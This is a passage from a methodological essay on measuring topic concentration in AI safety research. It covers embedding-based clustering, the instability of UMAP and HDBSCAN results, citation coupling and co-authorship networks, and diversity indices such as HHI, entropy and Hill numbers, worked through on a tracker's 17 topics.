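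The choice of corpus matters even more. The largest cluster, alignment foundations, contains 31% of the articles, whereas its nearest equivalent in the AI Safety Research Tracker, agent foundations, contains 1.2% of the conference papers.

Kirchner and colleagues also noticed that the number of arXiv papers in their corpus dropped sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. They suspected that they had missed recent papers, because they had started with a bibliography from 2020 and added later work by hand. To find more, they trained a classifier on the embeddings to distinguish their 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that these cite. Its AUC was 0.75, meaning that, given one unseen paper of each kind, it would rate the alignment paper higher about three times in four. They ran it on all the papers in cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, and added the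 4,621 that scored above 75%. The decline then disappeared, and the number of arXiv papers increased about as fast as the number of forum posts.

The decline was an artefact of data collection, but the corrected curve doesn't reliably measure growth either. The classifier easily rejected quantum physics papers, but distinguishing alignment papers from other AI papers is much harder, and an AUC of 0.75 leaves room for many mistakes. The cs.AI category was also growing quickly, so if the classifier wrongly accepted a constant share of its papers, the count of alignment papers would have risen even if alignment research had not.

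Kirchner and colleagues caution that articles in the same cluster need not share a method or an agenda. A large cluster is therefore not evidence of redundancy.

### How the settings decide the number of topics

Moiri Gamboni's *AI Safety Landscape*, a course project from about 2025, applied the pipeline to a much larger corpus. Gamboni wanted to replace a map of the field that the Future of Life Institute had published in 2017 and never updated. Gamboni first tried a general-purpose language model, but the similarity between its embeddings barely varied, so Gamboni switched to a commercial model that represents each paper as 2,048 numbers. HDBSCAN then grouped the 112,313 papers, finding 153 clusters and leaving 49.57% of the papers unassigned.

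The corpus consisted of every arXiv paper filed under cs.AI, which Gamboni later called a major mistake. Many safety papers are filed only under cs.LG, the category for machine learning. One is *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, among the best-known papers on control. Kirchner and colleagues had searched only cs.AI for missing papers, so their search also missed papers filed only under cs.LG.

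Gamboni searched for good settings automatically, scoring each combination by how dense the clusters were compared with the gaps between them. The minimum cluster size could range from 20 to 100 papers, and the best of at least 451 trials used 96. Gamboni points out that a value so close to the limit suggests a wider range might have produced a better result. The largest cluster had 2,844 papers, 29.6 times as many as the smallest, so the smallest had 96, the minimum allowed. A topic with fewer than 96 papers could not have appeared as its own cluster.

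Gamboni found no cluster on existential risk or formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) and attributed this to the category filter. The minimum cluster size could also have excluded these topics. New or neglected topics are the most likely to fall below the minimum, and they are the ones a funder looking for gaps would most want to see.

Other studies set very different minimum cluster sizes. The study of 209 papers on life cycle assessment used 15, so no theme with less than 7% of the papers could form a cluster. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), which analysed 270,926 documents from education communities on Reddit, used 541. It requested 10, 11, 13, 14 and 15 topics in separate runs and got the same five topics every time, plus a group of outliers. When it requested 12, it got 11 topics, and the number of outliers rose from 3,956 to 14,015.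 The study attributes the small number of topics to the structure of the data, but acknowledges that this holds for a minimum size of 541.

The setting that chooses branches from HDBSCAN's tree may affect measured concentration even more. Gamboni reports that the default tends to produce one or two large clusters and some small ones. Gamboni wanted fine-grained topics and chose an option that keeps only the ends of the branches, which gives many small clusters. The default would probably have made the same papers look dominated by one or two topics.

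Outliers also make concentration harder to measure. Gamboni's largest cluster contains 2.5% of all the papers but 5% of those assigned to a cluster, and neither figure is obviously the right one. The roughly 55,700 unassigned papers might include new lines of research and work that connects several topics, in which case leaving them out would hide much of the field's variety. Gamboni considered it more likely that the clustering settings needed further work.

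Since most cs.AI papers have nothing to do with safety, Gamboni also needed to identify the relevant clusters. Gamboni gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the ten papers closest to each cluster's centre, and it returned a label and a score for relevance to AI safety. It gave 0.95 to a cluster of 205 papers on jailbreaking language models (getting them to ignore their safeguards). But it also gave 0.90 to a cluster of 1,593 papers on motion planning for self-driving cars, and 0.80 to one of 240 papers on diagnosing heart disease from electrocardiograms. A measure of concentration in the clusters that scored at least 0.80 would therefore mostly reflect other fields.

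Arb Research tried clustering for the 2025 *Shallow Review*, but the review's *Methodology* page reports only that the result "wasn't very good", so readers can't tell whether the embeddings, the settings or the whole approach was at fault. Abstracts don't necessarily mention the aims or leaders that hold some agendas together, which may have been one difficulty. The team is still considering more specialised embeddings.

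ai-safety-graph's *alignment graph*, another pipeline for mapping the field, avoids one of Gamboni's problems by collecting papers from all of computer science, statistics and economics on arXiv. It then filters them for relevance before clustering and offers a choice of k-means, HDBSCAN and a third method.

### Why a map is not to scale

Projects like these usually present their results as a two-dimensional map, with papers as dots and clusters as coloured patches. Readers cannot infer from these maps that a topic is crowded because its patch is thick, or that a topic is neglected because its area is empty.

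A two-dimensional map cannot accurately show a large collection of papers that are all about equally different from one another, because at most three points on a plane can all be the same distance apart. In 768 dimensions, up to 769 points can be. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) describes a dataset in which the distances between points were so similar that no two-dimensional picture could meaningfully reproduce them.

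UMAP prioritises keeping neighbouring points together over preserving larger distances, but it can still separate neighbours. In data on cells, *EmbedOR* (2025) found that UMAP pulled some clusters apart unnecessarily and broke a continuous process of development into fragments. A flat map can also place distant points on top of each other, as *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) explains. The same paper shows that changing one setting in t-SNE, a similar method, can make the same data look like separate islands or connected regions.

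Density on the map is just as unreliable. t-SNE uses a different scale around each point, which removes differences in density, as *InfoClus* (2025) notes. UMAP also adjusts distances to each point's neighbourhood. A tight group of near-identical papers and a loose group of varied ones can therefore look equally dense.

For the same reason, researchers shouldn't look for clusters in the map itself. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) did this, running HDBSCAN on a two-dimensional map of neuroscience papers to get nine clusters. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* warns that such clusters should be used only to annotate the map, not for further analysis. Gamboni clustered papers in 37 dimensions and made a separate two-dimensional map, on which some clusters looked scattered. To make the map clearer, Gamboni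 considered clustering in two dimensions in future. That might help people browse the literature, but it would make the cluster sizes less reliable.

### Repeating the analysis

UMAP and k-means begin with random choices, so running the same analysis twice can produce different clusters. Careful researchers repeat the analysis with different random seeds (the numbers that determine those choices), embedding models and subsets of the corpus, then check how well the groupings agree.

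The standard measure of agreement between two groupings is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). Two groupings agree on a pair of papers if the papers are in the same group in both or in different groups in both. The ARI is the share of all pairs on which the groupings agree, corrected for chance with the same formula as Cohen's kappa.

An ARI of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than random groupings with the same cluster sizes. Suppose one run divides six papers into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another divides them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. The runs agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67%. Chance alone would give 51%, so the ARI is 0.32. Moving one paper lowers the ARI this much only because there are so few papers.

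*TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard programs often reach an ARI of only about 0.72 between runs, even with the same papers and settings. Agreement also varies by method. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) sorted 12,747 posts into 50 topics three times with each of three methods. The ARI was 0.87 for BERTopic, 0.53 for a method based on a language model, and 0.14 for LDA. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LDA, because the ARI requires one topic per post and LDA gives each post a mixture of topics.

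The most thorough check comes from library science. In *How Disciplinary Partnerships Shape Research Landscape in U.S. Library and Information Science Schools*, He and Lou (2026) sorted 15,934 publications into 15 themes using SPECTER2 embeddings, UMAP and a method that repeatedly merges the most similar groups. They then changed one thing at a time and compared the results with the original themes.

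| What He and Lou changed | Average ARI |
|---|---|
| Random seed for UMAP | 0.73 |
| Number of UMAP dimensions, from 5 to 50 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Clustering a random 80% of the publications | 0.75 |
| Repeating UMAP and the clustering on a random half | 0.52 |

The last figure is the most worrying, though it partly reflects the use of a new random seed for each half. Half of this corpus is still about 8,000 publications, more than three times the number of safety papers in the tracker, so clusters of the tracker's papers may well be even less stable.

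Anything from 13 to 18 themes was about equally stable, so the checks didn't identify a correct number either. He and Lou chose 15, partly from their knowledge of the field. Going from 14 to 15 separated citation analysis from the curation of scientific data, which they considered distinct areas. They kept the curation theme even though it did not reappear in any of the 20 models they fitted to half of the corpus.

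Stable clusters may not match the topics that people recognise, so some studies also compare them with human judgements. *Whose fairness?* (2026) compared clusters of 692 papers on AI bias with its own hand-made categories and found an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.53. A second UMAP projection gave three clusters instead of four, and the ARI fell to 0.36. The study took this to confirm that its categories hold regardless of the projection, which seems to overstate the result. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, compared two very different clustering methods and had two experts re-annotate 110 papers.

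The maps of AI safety have been checked much less thoroughly. Kirchner and colleagues reported that k-means gave robust clusters over repeated runs and that UMAP became unstable with fewer than 40 neighbours. When they added the 4,621 papers, they redrew the map and found the original clusters still in place, but they did not recluster the enlarged corpus. Gamboni reported several quality measures for a single clustering. Neither project published an ARI or tested its clusters on half of the corpus.

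An average ARI can also hide large differences between topics. He and Lou's study counted a theme as recovered in a half-corpus model if at least half of the publications in either the theme or its best match were in both. Three themes, including libraries and librarianship, were recovered in all 20 models, while three others were never recovered. One of those three, human–AI interaction and visualisation, was the third-largest of the 15 themes, with 1,330 publications, so the share of papers in the three largest themes would depend on a theme that none of the 20 models reproduced.

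## Grouping papers by shared references and shared authors

Researchers can group papers by their reference lists and author lists, without relying on the wording of the abstracts. A reference list shows which earlier work the authors drew on, and an author list shows who worked together.

### Three kinds of citation link

Direct citation links two papers when one cites the other. Bibliographic coupling links two papers when both cite the same earlier work. Co-citation links two papers when a later work cites both. If a paper on jailbreaks and a paper on monitoring both cite an older paper on adversarial examples, they are bibliographically coupled, even if neither cites the other. If a survey later cites both, they are also co-cited.

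Simply counting shared references would favour papers with long lists, since a survey with 300 references will share a few with almost anything in its field. *Complex Systems Science* (2012) therefore adjusts for length:

coupling = shared references / √(references in the first paper × references in the second)

If two papers have 40 and 90 references and share 12 of them, their coupling is 12/√(40 × 90) = 12/60, or 0.2. Coupling ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Lists of unequal length can't reach 1. If all 40 of the shorter paper's references appeared in the longer list, the coupling would still be only 0.67.

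Two papers can have high coupling for different reasons. They may build on a foundation that everyone in the field cites, in which case the overlap doesn't show much about what each one adds. They may both rely on the same narrow set of papers and miss relevant work elsewhere. Or they may report the same answer to the same question. The formula can't distinguish these cases, partly because it weights famous and obscure references equally. Two papers that share 12 rarely cited references probably have more in common than two that share 12 classics. Coupling is therefore useful for finding pairs that might repeat each other, but someone still has to compare what the papers establish.

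Researchers can calculate coupling as soon as a paper appears, because its reference list is already complete. Co-citation links two papers only after a later paper cites both. *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) notes that co-citation suits older papers and leaves out recent ones that nobody has cited yet. That is a serious limitation in AI safety, where over 90% of the AI Safety Research Tracker's papers date from 2024 or later. The delay has some benefit, because co-citation reflects which papers later researchers thought belonged together.

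Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, compared direct citation, co-citation and coupling. They assumed that an article with at least 100 references mostly cites work on one topic, so a good clustering should place most of that article's references in a few clusters. Direct citation did best, and it also takes much less computation. *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications* (2018) estimates that its database contained about 600 million direct citations, 30 billion co-citation links and 100 billion coupling links. But it adds that direct citation's advantage appears over longer periods, and that coupling may be preferable for small or medium datasets. Coupling is probably the better choice for AI safety papers, which are few and recent and have had little time to cite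 each other.

### Missing references

A citation database can link two documents only if it has a record of both. ETO's *Documentation* for the collection behind its research tools defines an article as a work in a journal, preprint server or similar venue. Forum posts and reports on company websites often fall outside that definition. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* left out blog posts because they usually lack useful metadata, the structured record of authors, dates and references that this kind of analysis needs.

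Missing references can substantially change the result. If six of the 12 shared references in the example above were forum posts missing from the database, only six shared references would remain, in lists of 34 and 84, and the coupling would fall from 0.2 to 0.11. Topics that developed on forums, such as agent foundations, will therefore tend to look more loosely connected than topics that developed at conferences, such as adversarial robustness. The posts themselves won't appear on the map, so it won't show any repetition among them.

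### CSET's clusters of safety research

The best-known citation map of AI safety is now mainly of historical interest. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used the Map of Science, which CSET built by grouping the world's research papers by their citations. The first version of the Map of Science had about 100,000 clusters (Price, 2021, *New Interactive Resource CSET Map of Science*).

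ETO (2024) explained in a presentation that the map's clustering maximised modularity. Modularity is the share of citation links that fall inside clusters, minus the share expected if each paper kept its number of links but the links led to random papers. Suppose a map has two clusters, each with half of the link ends, and 90% of links stay inside a cluster. Random links would stay inside 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% of the time, so the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. An algorithm tries many groupings and keeps the one with the highest modularity.

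Since nobody had labelled any of these clusters "AI safety", Toner and Acharya had to find the relevant ones. They worked in four steps:

1. They drew up keywords for robustness (making systems work reliably, even under attack), interpretability and reward learning (having a system infer what people want it to do), plus a few general terms.
2. They listed the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI.
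3. They read 20–30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters.
4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster with less than 40% relevant papers.

This method can find papers that a keyword search would miss, because it counts any paper whose citations place it in the right cluster. Eight clusters remained.

| Area | What the cluster contains | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
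|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, almost exclusively | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data, backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
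| Reward learning | Robots learning from and working with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour or feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

(Toner and Acharya give different estimates for the last two clusters in the main text and the appendix, without explanation.)

The eight clusters held 15,197 papers, compared with over 1.9 million in the nearly 2,000 clusters where more than half of the papers were about AI. Safety's share was about 0.8%, and Toner and Acharya reported it as possibly less than 1%. Counting only the papers they estimated to be relevant would lower the share to about 0.7%, while counting safety papers in other clusters would raise it by an unknown amount.

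All three areas grew in the second half of the 2010s. The robustness clusters had almost no papers before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015 and then quickly from around 2017. Interpretability also grew rapidly. Reward learning had more early papers and grew less steeply, perhaps because it was largely robotics research. Toner and Acharya suspected that much of the reward learning work had little to do with safety. They dropped a cluster of 548 papers on language processing, estimating that only 16% were relevant, though it included work on how models represent language internally. Interpretability of language models has since become a major part of safety research, so the old clusters are a poor guide to how the field is divided now.

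Toner and Acharya's most interesting finding about concentration is that adversarial examples dominated robustness research. The cluster devoted to adversarial examples held 72% of the robustness papers, and the other two clusters also contained some work on them. Toner and Acharya suggested, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the topic's prestige might have led researchers to neglect related problems.

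The choice of keywords probably exaggerated that dominance. The robustness list included "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning" but left out "distributional shift", the problem of a model being used on data unlike its training data, because the phrase was too common across machine learning. A cluster about distributional shift would have been much harder to find this way, and there may not have been one. *Use of diverse data sources to control which topics emerge* (2024) found that maps based on citations or text group research on diseases well but research on geographical locations badly. Distributional shift may resemble a location, since it comes up in many different areas of application. The keywords can't explain the size of the adversarial examples cluster, however, because the citations had already determined which papers were in it.

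Toner and Acharya also found a cluster that shows how citations can reveal a paper's audience. It held 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI, and they estimated that 41% were relevant to safety. Its most-cited work was Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, followed by *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by AI researchers that proposed technical research problems. A map based on text would probably have put that paper near other technical work.

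CSET's clusters are a poor way to follow a field over time. A major update in August 2021 replaced the eight clusters before the study appeared, so Toner and Acharya listed the closest matches in the new map. ETO's *Documentation* for the current clusters warns that users can't track them historically. To keep the clusters stable, ETO forms them only from papers published at least 1,000 days earlier, then adds each newer paper to the cluster it is most strongly connected to. ETO last formed the clusters in December 2025, so it used no papers published after early 2023. A topic that has emerged since then can't have its own cluster, and its papers will make older topics look larger.

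### Who works with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, uses co-authorship to measure how separate AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who study problems such as bias and accountability. The study covers 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Roytburg and Miller linked authors who had written a paper together and scored each author by combining the keyword scores of their papers. They classified authors as pure safety if their papers matched only safety keywords, and as mixed if their papers matched both safety and ethics keywords.

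They then removed everyone with only one paper in the corpus, which left 4,564 authors, or 22%. They argued that the network would otherwise be too sparse to analyse and that the results would depend on how many one-paper authors each field had. Removing these authors probably made the fields look less separate, because someone whose only paper is purely about safety can't be linked to a pure ethics author. It also raised the share of mixed authors from 18% to 51%.

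The main result concerns homophily, the tendency of researchers to work with others in their own group. Roytburg and Miller measure it as the share of collaborations that are within a group, without correcting for chance. They report 83.1%, with 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

The 83.1% can't refer to collaborations between authors who work exclusively on one field, as the paper interprets it. A pure safety author can't have written a paper with a pure ethics author, because the shared paper would count towards both of their scores, so homophily among pure authors would be 100%. The three percentages are also exactly what one would get if every author belonged to either safety or ethics. The calculation therefore seems to have assigned the mixed authors, who are half of the sample, to one field or the other, but the paper doesn't explain how.

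Roytburg and Miller tested whether 83.1% is more than chance by comparing the real network with two kinds of random network, generating each kind 1,000 times. For one kind they shuffled the labels among authors, and for the other they rewired the links while keeping each author's number of links the same. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either kind. They don't report its level in the random networks, but we can estimate it from their percentages. About 55% of link ends belong to safety authors and 45% to ethics authors, so random links would stay within a group about 0.55² + 0.45² = 51% of the time.

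But 51% is too low a baseline, because two co-authors share at least one paper and that paper affects both of their labels. Suppose every author has three papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and each author gets the label that most of their papers have. Two authors who share one paper would then have the same label 62.5% of the time, even though nobody chose a collaborator by field. Neither of the random networks preserves this effect. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels.

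Roytburg and Miller's other network links papers that share an author. It largely avoids the problem, because a paper's label doesn't depend on what else its authors wrote. Homophily in this network is 71.2%, compared with about 52% expected by chance, estimated the same way. Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference between the two networks to a few authors who work in both fields, but the effect of shared papers could explain some of it. The fields are probably separated, but less than the headline figure suggests.

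Roytburg and Miller's other evidence for a divide is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and they take this as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a small elite. With shuffled labels, the figure is still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from the network's overall structure.

*Mind the Gap!* also counted how many pairs of researchers could reach each other in five steps or fewer, where each step goes from one co-author to another. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher could, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But an appendix to the preprint reports an even lower figure for pairs of ethics researchers, 15.0%, and 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers. Ethics researchers were therefore slightly easier to reach from safety than from within their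 own field, which suggests that the ethics network is sparse rather than cut off.

### Co-authorship or citations?

Roytburg and Miller use co-authorship instead of citations because, they argue, writing a paper together shows full engagement with another person's research, and AI papers have enough authors to produce a dense network. They see citations as a noisy and imperfect sign of influence that runs in only one direction.

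Data quality favors grouping papers by shared authors rather than shared references. *Mapping scientific communities at scale* (2025) finds that open citation data still needs improvement, but good co-authorship records are available. Citations can also be perfunctory, whereas people usually choose their co-authors deliberately.

The argument from density is less convincing, because the network was so sparse that Roytburg and Miller had to remove 78% of the authors. The direction of citations isn't necessarily a drawback either. If ethics papers often cited safety papers but safety papers rarely cited them, that would be worth knowing, and a co-authorship network can't show it.

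Researchers can learn from each other without working together. Two groups with no authors in common may read each other's papers and avoid repeating them. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, which does not necessarily mean that ideas don't spread between groups. Co-authorship is therefore a reasonable way to study communities, but citations are more useful for studying redundancy because they give some indication of whether researchers know about each other's work.

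### Looking for shared problems

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, March 2026) addresses the same divide by comparing what the papers are about. It covers 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including the 383 from the pair's earlier review. They drew up a list of risks and remedies for each field. One of them read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three labels, including labels from the other field's list where they fitted. A safety label on an ethics paper, or the reverse, was a sign of a shared problem.

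They highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

- systems that nobody can interpret or explain
- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks and results
- inadequate governance
- a lack of transparency about data
- data that differs from the training data
- malicious use

They also found that the remedies in safety and ethics papers overlap in at least five areas, including methods for learning human values. Other work stayed within one field. For example, safety papers almost never involved the people affected by a system in its design, and ethics papers did not study how to monitor a model's written reasoning.

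A shared label doesn't make two papers redundant. In work labelled interpretability, ethics researchers often ask whether an explanation helps someone challenge an automated decision, while safety researchers more often try to work out what a network computes. The labels also depend on the judgement of one person, who chose from over 100 kinds of risk. Even so, the overlap fits with Roytburg and Miller's results, since two communities can have few authors in common and still work on many of the same problems.

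Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that separate fields may rediscover each other's concepts without citing them. Their map can't show how often this happens because it doesn't use reference lists, but adding them would be fairly simple. Among the papers labelled as interpretability, one could compare the average coupling between two papers from the same field with that between a safety paper and an ethics paper. If the second figure were much lower, the two fields would be working on a shared problem from separate literatures. Someone would then have to read some of the papers to find out whether researchers in the two fields were repeating each other's work or studying different questions.

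### Combining citations with text

Text similarity is likely to miss the connection between two groups that study the same problem but describe it in different words, and direct citation will miss it if neither group cites the other. Bibliographic coupling can still connect the groups if they cite the same earlier work, and co-citation can connect them once a later paper cites both. If they share no references and no later paper has cited both, all four measures are likely to miss the connection.

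Comparing coupling with text similarity is therefore more informative than using either alone.

| | Many shared references | Few shared references |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar text** | Close work within one literature, possibly repetitive | Parallel work by groups that may not know of each other |
| **Different text** | Different questions with a common foundation, or one question in two vocabularies | Probably unrelated, or a shared problem that nobody has yet noticed |

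A funder might look in the top right cell for accidental repetition, though missing forum posts could also put papers there. Since December 2025, CSET's map has used a single network that combines citations with text similarity. This may produce better clusters, but readers can't tell from the clusters alone where citations and text similarity disagree.

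## Turning topic counts into a measure of concentration

Taxonomies, clusters and citation maps can all produce a list of topics with the number of papers in each. A concentration index condenses that list into one number. The index is easy to calculate, but the result depends heavily on how finely the field is divided into topics before the papers are counted.

### Variety, balance and disparity

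*A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) concluded that the concepts of diversity used in ecology, economics and many other fields all combine some of the same three properties. Variety is the number of categories. Balance is how evenly the items divide among them. Disparity is how different the categories are from one another. The AI Safety Research Tracker has a variety of 17 and poor balance, since interpretability has 657 papers and AI welfare has two. Its counts don't measure disparity.

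An index that leaves out disparity can mislead. In Stirling's example, twenty kinds of beetle are less diverse than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Stirling points out that variety and balance depend on a judgement about disparity, because someone has to decide which things are different enough to count separately. The tracker's compilers made such a judgement when they listed red-teaming and adversarial robustness as two topics and all of interpretability as one.

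### Measuring balance and variety

In the formulas below, *n* is the number of topics and *p*ᵢ is the share of papers on topic *i*. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²

This is the probability that two papers picked at random are on the same topic, if the same paper can be picked twice. It ranges from 1/*n*, when all *n* topics are the same size, to 1, when every paper is on one topic.

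Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to guess the topic of a random paper:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ln *p*ₙ)

Shannon entropy is 0 when there is only one topic and ln *n* when all *n* topics have equal shares. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. The number of bits is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes/no questions needed to find out a paper's topic.

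The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, compares every topic with every other:

*G* = (sum of |*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ| over all *i* and *j*) / 2*n*

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all topics have equal counts and approaches 1 when one of many topics has nearly the entire total. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, endorses it as an indicator of balance but notes that it doesn't measure variety. A field with three equal topics and one with 30 equal topics both have a coefficient of 0.

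The Gini coefficient also changes when someone adds an empty topic to the list. Two of the 11 categories that Delaney and colleagues used for company papers were empty. The Gini coefficient of their counts is 0.62 with the empty categories and 0.54 without them, while the HHI is 0.24 either way. Whether the increase is desirable depends on the question. Someone looking for neglected topics may want an index that responds to gaps, but then the result depends on how many gaps the analyst thought to list. (The name can cause confusion too. Stirling uses "Gini" for 1 − HHI, which is a different quantity.)

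Entropy and the HHI are hard to interpret as amounts of diversity. A field with 16 equal topics has twice as many as a field with eight, but its entropy is 4 bits instead of 3, and 1 − HHI rises only from 0.875 to 0.938. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), therefore recommends converting every index into an effective number, which here means the number of equally sized topics that would give the same index value. Most of the common indices then become cases of one formula, known as the Hill number:

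*D*(*q*) = (*p*₁^*q* + *p*₂^*q* + … + *p*ₙ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

The order, *q*, determines how much large topics count. At order 0, the formula counts the topics that have any papers. At order 2, it gives 1/HHI. The formula is undefined at order 1, but as *q* approaches 1 the result approaches *e*^*H*, the exponential of Shannon entropy. As *q* grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share, so only the largest topic matters. Jost prefers order 1 because it weights each topic by its share, whereas lower orders favour rare topics and higher orders favour common ones.

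*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) reports a proof that Hill numbers are the only diversity measures that satisfy a short list of desirable properties, provided that all categories are completely different from one another. Topics within one research field probably don't meet that condition.

### The tracker's 17 topics

Each topic's share of the tracker's papers is its count divided by 2,328. The HHI is the sum of the squared shares, and entropy is the sum of each share multiplied by its negative logarithm.

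| Topic | Papers | Share, *p* | *p*² | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 0.282 | 0.080 | 0.357 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 0.196 | 0.039 | 0.320 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 0.128 | 0.016 | 0.263 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 0.123 | 0.015 | 0.258 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 0.085 | 0.007 | 0.210 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 0.070 | 0.005 | 0.187 |
| The other 11 topics together | 267 | 0.115 | 0.002 | 0.483 |
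| **Total** | **2,328** | **1** | **0.164** | **2.08** |

(The last two columns treat the 11 small topics separately and then add up the results.)

The four largest topics hold 73% of the papers. The HHI is 0.164, which means that two papers chosen at random are on the same topic about one time in six, and the effective number of topics is 1/0.164, or about 6.1. The entropy is 2.08 nats (about 3 bits), so the effective number from entropy is *e*^2.08, or about 8.0. The Gini coefficient is 0.65.

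Both 6.1 and 8.0 are correct. They differ because the HHI squares each topic's share, which gives small topics very little weight. The 11 smallest topics hold 11.5% of the papers and contribute 23% of the entropy, but only 1.2% of the HHI. Interpretability alone contributes 49% of the HHI. The HHI is therefore better for judging whether one or two topics dominate the field, and entropy is better for judging whether small topics survive.

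The effective number of topics falls from 17 at order 0 to 8.0 at order 1, and to 3.5 at the top of the range, where only interpretability's share matters. The steep drop between orders 0 and 1 comes from the many very small topics. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity* (2012), advise plotting the effective number against the order instead of choosing one value. When the curves for two fields cross, which field is more diverse depends on how much weight one gives small topics.

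None of these indices depends on which topics are large. If the tracker had found 657 papers on biological risk and three on interpretability, the HHI would still be 0.164. An index can therefore show that a field is concentrated, but not that it favours the wrong topics.

### The same papers under other taxonomies

Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards all concern attacks on models and how to stop them, so another analyst might reasonably have combined them into one topic. Interpretability is so large that someone might also have divided it into several. The table shows the effect of combining the first three topics and of dividing interpretability into five topics of equal size. The equal division is hypothetical, and the papers are the same throughout.

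| | The tracker's topics | Three topics merged | Interpretability split in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 17 | 15 | 21 |
| Share of the four largest | 73% | 89% | 53% |
| HHI | 0.164 | 0.238 | 0.100 |
| Effective number, from the HHI | 6.1 | 4.2 | 10.0 |
| Effective number, from entropy | 8.0 | 5.5 | 12.6 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The effective number of topics calculated from the HHI more than doubles between the merged and split versions, even though the papers are the same. Using entropy or the Gini coefficient instead doesn't solve the problem.

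Merging or splitting large topics changes the HHI most. Merging two topics with shares *a* and *b* raises it by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² is larger than *a*² + *b*² by that amount. Merging red-teaming with adversarial robustness adds 0.031, while merging biological risk with AI welfare adds about 0.000002. Splitting a topic with share *p* into *k* equal parts lowers the HHI by *p*²(1 − 1/*k*), so an analyst could make safety research look less concentrated just by dividing interpretability.

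This also affects comparisons between real projects. Silva's counts, which use 19 topics, give an effective number of 4.9, compared with the tracker's 6.1. The two projects divide red-teaming and adversarial robustness differently. Merging these into one topic in both projects changes the figures to 4.4 and 5.1, which shrinks the gap by about two fifths.

Comparisons between fine and coarse taxonomies are even less useful. As Jost explains, splitting every topic into two equal halves doubles the effective number, whatever the order. The effective number also can't exceed the number of clusters, so the highest possible value was 5 for Kirchner and colleagues and 153 for Gamboni.

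### Counting close topics as partly the same

Splitting interpretability has such a large effect because the indices so far treat its five parts as having nothing in common. Including the distance between topics reduces the effect. The Rao-Stirling index does this with a distance *d*ᵢⱼ for each pair of topics, from 0 for identical topics to 1 for completely different ones:

Rao-Stirling = sum of *d*ᵢⱼ × *p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ over all pairs of different topics

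If the sum includes each pair of topics in both orders, the Rao-Stirling index is the average distance between two papers picked at random, with papers on the same topic at distance 0. (Stirling includes each pair once, which halves the result.) If all different topics are at distance 1 from each other, the index equals 1 − HHI. Leinster and Cobbold show how to convert the index into an effective number, 1/(1 − Rao-Stirling).

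Suppose a field has 100 papers, 40 on interpretability, 30 on red-teaming and 30 on adversarial robustness, with these invented distances:

| | Interpretability | Red-teaming | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Red-teaming** | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Adversarial robustness** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |

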